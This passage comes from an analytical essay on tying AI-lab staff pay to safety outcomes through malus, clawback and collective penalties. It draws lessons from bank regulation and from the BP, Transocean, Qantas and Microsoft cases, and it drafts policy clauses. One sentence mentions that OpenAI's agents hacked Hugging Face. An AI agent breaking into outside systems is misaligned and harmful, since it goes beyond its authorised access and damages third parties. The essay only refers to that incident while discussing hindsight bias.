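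The latest American figures are open to the same doubt. *Clawbacks* (2026) reports Olga Usvyatsky's finding that 142 companies flagged an error correction in the first half of 2026, down from 206 in the same period of 2024. Companies may be making fewer errors or admitting fewer. If a lab's incident reports fell after it introduced pay penalties, it would also find it hard to tell whether there were fewer incidents or staff were reporting fewer of them.

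A second study, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015), compared 236 adopters with 236 similar companies and found that managers changed how they made profits look better. The two main ways are to adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers won't pay, and to change the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Auditors may challenge an estimate, but they have no grounds to object to a smaller research budget.

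After adopting clawbacks, companies inflated profits less through estimates and more through business decisions. About 58% of adopters made this switch, compared with 30% of other companies. Total manipulation did not fall, and may have risen slightly. The extra profit disappeared within three years. The switch occurred mainly among fast-growing companies and companies with many short-term investors, which were under the most pressure to meet earnings targets. CFO Dive describes another study in which executives met their targets by lowering the company's tax rate.

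AI labs are fast-growing companies too, and their staff could make a similar switch. If the policy penalised only skipped tests, a team in a hurry might run every required test with too few attempts. Both fault-based and no-fault triggers are vulnerable to this, because people will look for conduct the list doesn't cover.

### Effects on pay and risk-taking

People who can lose pay through bad luck will probably ask for more of it. A careful engineer with a 2% chance of losing $1 million loses $20,000 on average, and would want at least that much in compensation, or more if the engineer dislikes risk. Fortune (2022) reported on a Bank of England study of six large British banks, in which researchers found some evidence that longer deferral had raised bankers' total pay. Dambra and his colleagues found no such rise for chief executives under Rule 10D-1, which may be because companies have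 recovered only small sums under that rule. A lab that put millions of dollars of an engineer's shares at risk would be more likely to have to raise the engineer's pay in return.

Bank of England researchers also tested malus in a laboratory. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019), in *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, first asked participants to invest an imaginary inheritance, to see how much risk they would take with their own money. Participants then chose investments for an imaginary bank and could earn real cash bonuses under one of three schemes, assigned at random. The first group's bonus rose in proportion to the investment's return, and the second group's did the same up to a cap. The third group had no cap but lost the bonus if the investment failed in the next period, whatever the reason, which made this a no-fault malus.

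People with the plain proportional bonus took more risk than they had with their own money. Those facing malus or a cap chose high-risk investments less often. But when people got a bonus only for reaching a high target, every group took more risk, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

Malus didn't make people put in less effort. In a task where participants did sums to discover more investments, 7% of the malus group attempted no sums, compared with 9% of the proportional group and nearly 20% of the capped group. The experiment couldn't show whether people would refuse risky work, which may be a greater danger at a lab. Even careful teams have more incidents with the most dangerous models, so a good engineer might avoid testing them and leave the job to someone less cautious.

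In a follow-up with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that malus also had a much weaker effect when bonuses depended on beating other people. Participants took less risk if their team had to avoid a loss, which matters for how a lab divides a penalty within a team. These experiments had small stakes, and nobody's career was at risk. Still, a lab that rewards staff for releasing a model before a competitor shouldn't expect malus alone to make them careful.

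### Qantas and Microsoft

The Australian airline Qantas cut executives' bonuses without first finding anyone at fault. On 30 June 2025, the last day of its financial year, it detected a cyberattack that affected millions of customers. The board reduced the score that determines top executives' annual bonuses from 139% to 124% of target. This cost the chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, A$250,000 and the other executives A$550,000 between them, according to Qantas' *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The board said the cut reflected "shared accountability". It acknowledged that investigations might continue for some time but wanted to settle the effect on pay that year.

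Qantas acted quickly, but the penalty was small. Hudson lost about 11% of her annual bonus, and her total pay still rose from A$4.38 million to A$6.31 million, as Bloomberg's *Qantas CEO, Top Executives Lose $522,000 in Pay for Cyberattack* (2025) noted. Qantas had imposed much larger penalties a year earlier, after a detailed review of who was accountable for its unlawful outsourcing of ground staff. The former chief executive lost a long-term award worth A$8.36 million, and he and other accountable executives also lost A$4.1 million in bonuses. The board evidently felt able to take far more once it had examined individuals' responsibility.

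After Russian and other hackers had broken into Microsoft's systems, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board in 2024 to reduce his cash bonus in recognition of his personal accountability for security. The board thought the company's performance had been extremely strong, and its usual measures would have given him $10.66 million. It paid him $5.2 million instead, Fortune (2024) reported.

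That halved the bonus, but cash was a small part of his pay. He also received about $71.2 million in stock awards, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and his total pay rose from $48.5 million to more than $79 million, according to GeekWire. Without the cut, the total would have been about 7% higher. A lab's board shouldn't depend on the chief executive volunteering for a pay cut. Since lab executives are also paid mostly in shares, the board would need to apply any penalty to those shares.

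### A mixed design

The best arrangement is probably a small no-fault cut for top executives and fault-based penalties for everyone else. Executives decide how many models to launch and how much to spend on safety, and it is often hard to trace a failure to any one of their decisions. They can also usually afford to lose some pay to bad luck. An engineer has little control over the lab's overall risk, and the board can judge the engineer's conduct much better from the test records than from the incident.

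The no-fault cut should apply only to serious events. An executive shouldn't automatically lose pay because a harmless evaluation finished three days late. The cut should also be modest, because it will often fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The Swiss government's cuts at Credit Suisse averaged about 5% of a year's cash pay.

The following clauses could be added to the model clause. They are the author's draft, and the percentage is only a suggestion.

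6. After a serious event under 1(c) or 1(d), the committee must cancel 10% of the unvested pay due to vest in the next 12 months for the chief executive and any other executive who had the power to delay the launch or pay for better safeguards. It does not have to find fault.
7. The committee may impose any other pay penalty only on a person who acted wrongly or carelessly, or who knew or should have known of the problem and did too little about it.
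8. A cut under clause 6 does not settle whether an executive was at fault. The committee may impose a further penalty under clause 7 when the investigation ends.
9. An executive who deliberately hides a serious event loses all unvested pay.

At Anthropic, the automatic cut would be about $6 million for each of the Amodeis, slightly more than Nadella gave up. This assumes that each one's $244 million in new units vests evenly over four years, but press accounts say only "several years."

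The main weakness is that the executives who face the automatic cut are also best placed to hide an incident. Clause 9 is meant to deter this. With four equal years of pay still to vest, an executive who reports an event loses 2.5% of the total, while one who hides it and is caught loses all of it. On pay alone, hiding makes sense only if the chance of being caught is below 2.5%. But executives might also want to protect the share price or their own jobs, so the lab still needs a way for staff to report incidents without going through them.

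## Handling evidence that arrives late or can be read two ways

Some failures go unnoticed for years without anyone concealing them. If testers underestimate what a model can do, the lab may find out only when someone repeats the test with better methods or the model does harm. By then, the people responsible may have little unvested pay left. A board can learn of trouble sooner by following leading indicators, which are signs that safeguards are weakening, than by following lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already occurred. Companies often tie pay to lagging indicators because injuries are easy to count, but at BP and the drilling company Transocean these indicators gave a false picture of safety.

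### Good injury figures at BP and Transocean

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. The Chemical Safety Board, a US government agency, urged BP to set up an independent panel. BP paid for the panel, and James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of the company's American refineries.

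BP had worked hard on personal safety, such as preventing slips and falls, and its injury rates had improved. It had paid less attention to process safety, the control of dangerous materials. A refinery's pipes can corrode for years while its injury rates stay low. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable.

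BP could have counted the warning signs before the explosion. ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries* lists some that the panel's consultants found: overdue equipment tests, thinning pipes that staff had ignored, and near misses that the company had not learned from. The CSB later called on BP to adopt new safety indicators and improve its incident reporting.

In April 2010, Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still called 2010 its "best year in safety performance" (Barr, 2011, *Bonuses come first at Transocean*) and paid its executives part of their safety bonus.

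According to Transocean's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report, safety determined a quarter of each executive's bonus, split equally between two measures. The first was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches. The second gave each incident points for the harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death.

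The fleet collected 7,133 points in 2010. Even if Transocean counted each of its nine dead employees separately, their deaths added only 270 points, less than 4% of the total. The formula would have paid 115% of the safety target in the year of the explosion.

Because of the deaths, the compensation committee overrode the injury-rate result and paid nothing for it. It still paid 134% of target for the points measure, which left the safety part of the bonus at 67.4%. That part was worth about $150,000 to the chief executive, whose target bonus equalled his $900,000 salary. The committee had been stricter in earlier years, when fewer people had died.

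| Year | Injuries per 200,000 hours | Deaths | Safety bonus, % of target | Whole bonus, % of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 2 | 0 | 87.4 (average) |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 9 | 67.4 | 44.8 |

The injury rate improved each year while deaths rose. In correspondence published by Transocean (2011), Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked why the committee had withheld bonuses over deaths in 2008 and 2009 but paid them in 2010. The amended report attributes the 2009 decision to deaths in four regions within a short time. It gives no reason for paying the points-based half of the safety bonus in 2010. *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* (Dittrick) reports that, after the press coverage, senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

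The points measure was sensible because it gave weight to near misses, but the manager responsible for each rig was the first to score its incidents, subject to company review. Transocean also averaged the points over more than 100 rigs, so a disaster on one rig hardly changed the result. An AI lab that averaged safety scores over all its models would have the same problem.

### The same indicators at an AI lab

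A lab can count overdue evaluations, waived safeguards and ignored alerts before anyone gets hurt, while incidents and misuse reveal a failure only after it has happened. Each of these measures misses some failures.

| Indicator | Type | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue evaluations | Leading | Tests that staff ran on time but badly, or never scheduled |
| Waived safeguards | Leading | Safeguards that staff switched off without asking, or that never worked |
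| Ignored alerts | Leading | Dangers that no monitor was looking for |
| Incidents | Lagging | Weaknesses that have not yet caused harm |
| Misuse | Lagging | Users whom the lab has not caught |

A clean safety record proves little when a lab has launched only a few models. If each launch carried a 14% risk of a serious incident, a lab would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 launches without one (0.86²⁰), so 20 clean launches can't rule out a risk nearly that high. Misuse figures can mislead in the other direction, because a lab that improves its monitoring will catch more misuse and look less safe.

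Leading indicators, such as waivers and overdue tests, produce false alarms. A waiver can be a sound decision, and most overdue tests will reveal no problem once they are run. These indicators should therefore open a case or prompt an audit, but the committee should not turn them into a score that sets bonuses, because staff could improve the score by closing alerts without reading them.

An evaluation that finishes on time is useful only if it can measure what the model can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. They work at METR, which rates a model by how long humans need for the tasks it completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) gave an example from that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated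 about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that a computer can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged whether the evaluations were useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

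On checkable tasks, the trend in AI models' time horizons is easier to measure than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the estimates for individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

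Nobody may ever know whether a model was truly above some level, so a pay policy should not depend on that. Pay can depend instead on whether staff ran the test on time, reported the whole range and took precautions if the range included the threshold. If task length doubles every four months, as METR's original chart indicated, it grows almost threefold in six months, so a test six months overdue may describe a much weaker generation of models.

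### How long a failure can stay hidden

Suppose a hidden failure has a 10% chance of coming to light each year. The chance that it is still hidden after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that it has come to light is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table uses invented yearly chances to show the result for Britain's four-year minimum deferral, seven-year minimum clawback period and ten-year extended clawback period.

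| Chance of discovery each year | Found within 4 years | Found within 7 years | Found within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| 10% | 34% | 52% | 65% |
| 25% | 68% | 87% | 94% |

If each undiscovered failure has a 10% chance of surfacing each year, 34% of failures surface while the employee still has some unvested pay from the award. Another 18% surface between the fourth and seventh years, when the lab would need clawback. The remaining 48% surface too late for the lab to withhold or claw back pay, if they surface at all.

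Even the 34% is too high an estimate of what malus can achieve, because pay usually vests in stages. Suppose it vests in four equal yearly instalments. In the first year, 10% of failures surface, while all the deferred pay is still unvested. Another 9% surface in the second year, when three-quarters is unvested, 8.1% in the third, when half is, and 7.3% in the fourth, when a quarter is. Averaged over all failures, malus could cancel only about 23% of the deferred pay, compared with 34% if the whole award vested at the end of the fourth year.

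A lab should probably have a clawback period of at least seven years and hold back part of its top executives' shares for as long, so that it can rely on malus for them. Holding back everyone's shares for that long would be expensive, because many engineers will change jobs within seven years and would want more pay in return for waiting.

The lab would find more old failures by looking harder for them than by extending the deferral period. Raising the yearly chance of discovery from 10% to 25% doubles the share found within four years, from 34% to 68%. Keeping the chance at 10% and extending the period from four years to seven raises the share only to 52%. The lab could retest older models whenever its methods improve, and audit a random sample of past approvals.

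The yearly chance of discovering a fault will vary. Heavy use after a launch may expose one within weeks, while a retired model may have no one left to test it. The old model's test result still matters, though, if the lab used the same faulty test on the next model.

### Taking pay from other years

According to official guidance on the PRA Rulebook, misconduct and failures of risk management can take years to come to light. The guidance allows a bank to cut any variable pay the person still has at risk, even if that pay relates to neither the year of the failure nor the year it was discovered.

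Suppose a manager approves a badly tested model in 2027 and the lab discovers the mistake in 2032. The 2027 award has fully vested, but the manager still has unvested shares from 2030 and 2031. Under the British approach, the committee could cancel some of those shares instead of suing for the old ones. Canceling them is much easier, but the manager earned them for work that may have been excellent. The award terms should warn staff that earlier conduct can cost them later pay, and the committee should take no more than it could have taken from the award for the year of the failure.

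This doesn't help with people who have left and have no unvested pay. Under the guidance, banks should consider all relevant factors when deciding whether it is reasonable to pursue their vested pay. A lab might reasonably pursue a former executive for millions of dollars but not a junior engineer for a sum smaller than the legal bill.

Under the guidance, banks should also reconsider any penalty they imposed before they knew the full impact, and adjust it where appropriate, taking account of what they have already deducted. With such a rule, JPMorgan might have reconsidered Jamie Dimon's bonus after the Senate's report. The guidance also calls for banks to freeze vesting while a case is still under investigation, which avoids having to recover the money afterwards.

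### Hindsight and outcome bias

The longer a committee waits, the more it knows about how things turned out, which makes it harder to judge the original decision fairly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Other groups were each told a different ending, and each rated that ending more likely than the uninformed readers did.

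Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. In one experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew how an event turned out to answer as if they didn't, and they still rated that outcome too likely. A committee can't solve the problem just by telling its members to ignore what happened.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied a related error in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate, and the man recovered in some versions of the case and died in others. People rated the decision as worse when he died, although they had all the information the doctor had, including the odds. Those asked generally agreed that the outcome should not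 affect their rating.

The participants were students judging short written cases, and a committee with months of evidence might do better. It might also do worse, because an angry public will want someone to blame. Warnings stand out more after a disaster, as may be true of those OpenAI missed before its agents hacked Hugging Face. Even the Baker panel examined BP after an explosion. BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries, but only one had the disaster, so the same lapses can precede very different outcomes.

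### Judging the decision as it looked that day

The committee should ask what the person knew, or should have known, on the day of the decision, and what a careful colleague would have done with that information. To answer this years later, the committee needs a record made at the time. Whoever approves a launch or waives a safeguard could write half a page giving the main evidence, the strongest reason against the decision, a rough probability of serious harm, and what would change their mind. The lab should store the note where nobody can edit it.

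Staff may respond by writing notes that commit them to nothing. Asking them for a probability makes this harder, and over many decisions the lab can compare the estimates with what happened. If risks that a manager put at 1% come true in five out of 50 launches, the manager is either very unlucky or bad at judging risk.

Reviewers should also judge the file without knowing the outcome. Someone outside the team would remove anything written after the decision, and the employee would check that the file still contained the evidence in their favour. The reviewers would write down their verdict before learning what happened. If the incident is so famous that they already know, the lab could mix the file with several from similar launches that ended well and ask them to rate each one. If reviewers rate the decision no worse than the others, the employee was probably unlucky, or the whole lab was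 careless.

Hiding the outcome from the reviewers deprives them of some evidence, because an incident makes it more likely that a team was careless. The committee can consider that evidence after the reviewers give their verdict, and should explain in writing any decision to depart from the verdict.

There is also a conflict with the British rule on revisiting penalties, because a committee that reconsiders a case once the damage is known will be tempted to find more fault. The committee should decide fault separately from the size of the penalty. The full extent of the damage can change the amount, but only new evidence about what the person knew or did should change the finding on fault.

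### When the evidence was ambiguous from the start

Even complete records sometimes leave the facts unclear. In its assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

In such cases the committee should consider the expected cost of each choice as well as which interpretation was more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alert has a 70% chance of being a software fault and a 30% chance of being a real break-in that would cost $100 million. Pausing the model for a day would cost $2 million and prevent the loss. Although the alert is probably a software fault, ignoring it has an expected cost of $30 million, compared with $2 million for pausing. An employee who saw both possibilities and did nothing made a bad decision, even if the alert turned out to be a software fault.

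If the precaution had cost $50 million, carrying on would have been defensible even if the break-in was real. An employee who recorded both interpretations and gave a sensible reason for the choice should keep their pay. The committee should be suspicious of someone who told colleagues only about the interpretation that allowed the launch.

The following clauses, again the author's draft, could be added to the policy:

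10. The committee may take a pay penalty from any unvested pay, whichever year it relates to, and may claw back vested pay for seven years after the award. It may not take more than it could have taken from the award for the year of the failure.
11. The committee must judge fault on what the person knew or should have known at the time. Where possible, reviewers must give a written verdict before they learn the outcome.
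12. If the committee imposes a penalty before the full effects are known, it must set a date to review it. The review may raise or lower the amount, but may change a finding of fault only on new evidence about what the person knew or did.
13. Where the evidence had more than one reasonable interpretation, choosing the wrong one is not in itself a fault. Ignoring a serious danger that a cheap precaution would have prevented is.

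The limit in clause 10 could protect someone whose award was worth little in the year of a disastrous decision but much more afterwards, as is common with awards at a fast-growing lab. The board could set the limit in shares instead of dollars, so that it rises with the share price.

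## Dividing a penalty among individuals, managers and teams

Hundreds of people may work on a model before a lab releases it. Some prepare the training data, others run the tests or build the filters, and several managers approve the result. If the model later causes serious harm, each of them can say, often truthfully, that their part was small and that somebody else could have stopped the release. The compensation committee then has to decide who should lose pay and how much.

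The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is in charge or everyone together. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether they had acted knowingly and freely.

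His later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), makes that test easier to apply. After an enormous oil spill, asking who left out the usual precautions when drilling the well is more likely to produce a name than asking who caused the spill. Thompson also wouldn't excuse executives just because they didn't foresee a subordinate's particular mistake, since some mistakes are common enough that any competent manager should expect them. A lab's head of research can't know which team will cut a test short, but should expect some team to try it when a launch is near.

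Thompson accepts that the harm from a disaster can exceed the individuals' combined faults. A committee therefore shouldn't expect the penalties to match the damage.

He also criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. The commission wrote that "information was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, so readers couldn't tell which jobs needed to change. A lab's investigators should name the people who made each decision, even if the committee penalises none of them.

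### Why a shared penalty gives little incentive

Making everyone pay is the simplest way to avoid arguing about blame, but Bengt Holmström explained the problem with it in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a team whose members each choose how hard to work. Nobody can observe another member's effort, only the team's total output (Border's notes on the paper, 2004).

Suppose the team produces output worth *x*, and member *i* chooses effort *aᵢ* at a personal cost of *c(aᵢ)*. The best effort for the team as a whole is the level at which a little more work would add exactly as much output as it costs:

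∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *c′(aᵢ)*

If *n* members divide the output equally, each gets only 1/*n* of what their extra work produces, so they stop earlier, at the point where:

(1/*n*) ∂*x*/∂*aᵢ* = *c′(aᵢ)*

In a team of 200 that splits its output equally, someone whose extra hour adds $1,000 of output receives $5 of it. So each person is tempted to rely on the others, which economists call free riding.

Holmström's solution was to have someone outside the team, such as the company's owner, run a scheme in which the members' total pay need not equal the value of what they produced. If the team misses its target, every member loses pay and the owner keeps the money. A lab should likewise keep any forfeited pay, because sharing it among the rest of the team would let them profit from a colleague's penalty.

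This works when members don't mind risk, but Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that it doesn't always produce the best effort when they do. If the money has to stay within the team, Rasmusen found that the most widely effective scheme is a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when the result is bad. No lab could defend that to its staff, because it would be grossly unfair even if it gave them the right incentives.

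In the simplest version of Holmström's model, a team is certain to miss its target if one person doesn't put in enough effort, but one careless engineer in a lab usually changes the chance of an incident only slightly. To use invented figures, if a lab would cancel $10 million of pay after a serious incident and divide the loss equally among 200 people, each would stand to lose $50,000, compared with a leader who would lose $2 million.

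| | One of 200 staff | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Pay lost after an incident | $50,000 | $2 million |
| How far the person can lower the risk | 0.1 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Expected gain from doing so | $50 | $100,000 |

The leader has 40 times as much to lose as the engineer and 50 times as much influence, so the leader's incentive is 2,000 times as strong. If the precaution takes a weekend that the engineer values at $1,000, a $50 gain won't persuade them. To raise the gain to $1,000, the lab would have to put $1 million of each person's pay at risk, or $200 million altogether. Yet if the incident would cost $100 million, that weekend's work is worth $100,000 to the lab.

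Penalising the lapse itself works better, as with the skipped test in the earlier launch example. With a $50,000 penalty and a 10% chance of being caught, skipping the precaution would cost the engineer $5,000 on average, and the other 199 people would lose nothing.

The leader's incentive depends on how much they can actually reduce the risk. Someone who could lower it by only half a percentage point would gain $10,000 in expected pay. The penalty also has to suit the person, since losing $2 million would hardly matter to a founder with shares worth billions. A percentage of unvested pay is therefore a better measure than a fixed sum.

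### The people around the culprit

British supervisors don't want banks to stop at the person who made the mistake. When a bank has suffered misconduct or a material failure of risk management, the guidance on the PRA Rulebook expects it to consider cutting the pay of three other groups:

- **People who knew, or should have known, and did too little about it.** At a lab, this might be an engineer who saw that a filter was switched off and assumed that somebody else would mention it.
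- **People responsible through their role or seniority.** These include the senior staff who set the bank's culture and strategy. A lab's equivalent might be an executive who set a launch date that left no time for the tests.
- **Senior people in control functions that failed.** A head of security who never checked whether the alerts worked could fall into this group.

A person in one of these groups need not lose as much as the culprit. The bank can consider how culpable each person was and how close they were to the incident. For clawback after a failure of risk management, the rule text in the PRA's *Appendices to CP16/24 Remuneration Reforms* (2024) requires the bank to consider each person's closeness to the failure and level of responsibility. Under the guidance, banks should also record how much each employee lost for each incident.

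If a failure was "collective or pervasive", as when a whole department has been careless, a bank may shrink the total it sets aside for that year's bonuses, either for the business unit or for the entire firm. It may cut individuals' pay as well. Shrinking the bonus pool can affect people who did nothing wrong.

For years, the part of this guidance about managers seems to have had little effect. In *Remuneration reform* (2024), the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks' conduct, reported an analysis of events that had led banks to apply malus to some employees. In 80% of these events, no senior manager lost any pay.

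The banks may have been right in some of those cases, for example if the failure was small or was the work of one dishonest trader whom no reasonable manager would have caught. But the guidance already told banks to consider managers, and the regulators found little evidence that they did so consistently. A lab whose policy merely allows penalties for managers could expect a similar result, especially if those managers help decide whom to investigate.

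The PRA responded with a new rule, which took effect on 16 October 2025. Under rule 11.4A of the PRA Rulebook, a bank must set criteria for when it is reasonable to hold a material risk taker responsible "by virtue of their role or seniority". When someone meets the criteria, the bank must consider adjusting their pay, but it may decide against a cut.

Banks supported the idea but disliked the wording. In its 2025 response, the Building Societies Association asked, "Reasonable by whose standards?" According to the PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025), others wanted to know what to do when the link between a manager and a bad outcome was unclear, or when market turmoil had contributed to it. One respondent suggested deleting "seniority". The PRA kept the text and declined to add guidance, because banks differ so much and detailed instructions would limit their discretion.

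It is too early to say whether the rule works, because it applies only to performance years that began after it took effect. A bank whose year starts in January will first use it for 2026 bonuses, which banks commonly settle early in 2027. Unlike the PRA, which has to write for hundreds of different businesses, a single lab can specify what it expects of each manager, such as checking every month which tests are overdue.

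### Penalising the whole team

One advantage of collective penalties is that they draw on what colleagues know about each other's work, which is often far more than a committee knows. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover, 1997) gives an example of two managers who repeat a task. It was best to make each manager's pay depend on both managers' results, even though the employer could measure each one's separately. Shared pay gave the managers a reason to watch each other and a way to punish a colleague who slacked. A team might also come to take pride in careful testing.

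This is more likely in a small group. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, showed that when an employer sees only joint output, small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones, and found that American survey data fitted this. In a test team of ten, each person might lower the risk of an incident by two percentage points. If each has $50,000 at stake, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each of them, 20 times as much as to a member of the group of 200. They would also notice if a colleague had stopped checking results.

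Employers do use group pay where people work in teams. Corts (2007) cites a study of American clothing manufacturers in which 80% of the team-based businesses used group incentives and 30% paid individuals by the piece, so at least 10% did both. Of those with traditional assembly lines, 98% paid individuals by the piece and none used group incentives. These figures don't measure whether the choice of pay improved the work, and they concern rewards for making clothes. In the follow-up to the Bank of England's malus experiment, people took less risk when their team had to avoid a loss. That arrangement is closer to a penalty, though the stakes were small.

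The objections are stronger when the penalty is large. Most of the 200 people in the example had nothing to do with the failure and couldn't have prevented it. The best of them can easily find other jobs, and a rival could readily replace $50,000 of lost pay. The lab might therefore lose careful engineers because of someone else's mistake. Marx and Squintani also note that joint penalties may be illegal or violate company or union policy, and can cost more than penalties based on individual work.

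The greatest danger for a lab is that staff won't report failures. An engineer who reports a hidden failure would cost 199 colleagues $50,000 each, or nearly $10 million in total. Even someone willing to lose their own $50,000 might hesitate to make their friends lose theirs. Members of small teams monitor each other, which makes them careful but can also help them keep a failure secret.

Marx and Squintani describe a milder arrangement, in which an employer tells team members to monitor each other but penalises a failure to monitor only if the team's results are poor. In some circumstances, this is enough to get people to work hard. The employer doesn't have to check every review, but the arrangement suits routine work better than safety. Serious incidents are rare, so a reviewer who approved tests without reading them could go unpunished for years. A lab should therefore check a random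 sample of reviews whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Collective penalties are probably worth keeping only for small teams where careless practice was common, and even then they should be modest. Anyone who objected or reported the problem beforehand should be exempt.

### Safety staff who cannot stop a release

Safety staff need separate treatment because they are often close to a failure without having the power to prevent it. Suppose a reviewer with $500,000 of unvested pay warns that a model has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, and the executives release it anyway. If an incident would cost the reviewer all that pay, the expected loss is $50,000 from a decision other people made. If the executives follow one objection in five, objecting reduces the expected loss only to $40,000. A sensible person might prefer a job on the product team, where the risk to their pay is no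 greater and they have more say.

Giving immunity to anyone who objects creates the opposite problem. Even a release that the reviewer considers safe might have a 1% chance of an incident, so approving it would cost the reviewer $5,000 in expected pay, while objecting would cost nothing. A reviewer who doubted only five of 50 releases would have a reason to object to all 50. The executives could no longer tell which five the reviewer really doubted, and would probably start ignoring every objection.

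The lab can avoid both problems by judging reviewers on their own work. They should lose pay if they faked a result, approved a test they hadn't read or kept quiet about a danger they had found. If they did the review competently and told the right person what it showed, they should keep their pay, whether they supported the release or not.

Someone with a veto, by contrast, shares in the decision. The PRA Rulebook similarly counts an employee who can approve or veto new products as a material risk taker, along with any voting member of a committee that has that power. A head of safety who can block a launch but carelessly lets it through should face a penalty alongside the executives. The committee deciding the penalty should check whether the head of safety could use the veto in practice, since it is of little use if the chief executive dismisses anyone who exercises it.

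British rules protect the independence of control staff in other ways too. Banks must pay them enough to attract qualified people, and must base their pay on the objectives of their own job, not on how well the business they oversee performs. The remuneration committee directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Under the guidance on the PRA Rulebook, control staff should have a say in someone's pay when they are worried about that person's behaviour, and bonuses should usually be a smaller part of their own pay than of pay in the units they control.

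An AI lab would find it hard to follow these rules closely. If most of its revenue comes from one family of models, safety staff who hold its shares gain whenever a launch succeeds, even one they ought to oppose. Paying them more in cash and less in shares would reduce the conflict, but they would miss out on gains that have made some colleagues rich. At the least, the head of a product should have no influence over the bonuses or penalties of the people who test it.

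### Deciding who is responsible in advance

Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to assign responsibility before the next failure. An organisation should name people to watch for weaknesses in how it works and to correct them or recommend changes. If those people neglect that duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. Thompson admits that this creates "more hands", but with more precisely defined duties.

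British banks already do something like this under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the government introduced in 2016. Each bank must identify its most senior decision-makers and set out each one's responsibilities in a written statement. A responsibilities map shows how the bank divides the work among them. A regulator normally has to approve a senior manager before they start. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *UK regulatory reform* that the Prudential Regulation Authority has taken enforcement action against a firm over omissions in one of these statements.

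The statements matter for pay because the guidance expects banks to break senior managers' responsibilities into specific tasks and, when setting bonuses, to consider how well each manager performed them. After a serious failure, the remuneration committee can also expect an accountability review, which identifies who was responsible directly and who through seniority or oversight. The review is easier if the bank has already written down everyone's duties.

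Britain is now simplifying the regime. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), ministers plan to repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators set the requirements in their own rules. Most of the complaints were about certifying less senior staff, which requires some firms to carry out thousands of assessments every year. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, EconoTimes (2026) reported. Under a related plan, companies could notify the FCA of certain senior appointments instead of seeking its approval, which some lawyers told Law360 could let in "bad apples".

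A lab can learn from those complaints by mapping only a few important jobs. It shouldn't go too far, because some respondents to the government warned that too few senior roles could leave gaps or put too much responsibility on the remaining people. The following map is an invented example.

| Responsibility | Person | Power the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests finish before the launch decision | Head of evaluations | To postpone the decision and obtain more computing time |
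| Safeguards work for everyone who has access | Head of product | To switch off access |
| Nobody can copy the model's weights without permission | Head of security | To block any employee's access, including an executive's |
| Serious warnings reach the board | Head of safety | To meet directors without the chief executive |
| The lab launches only if all of these are in order | Chief executive | To cancel the launch |

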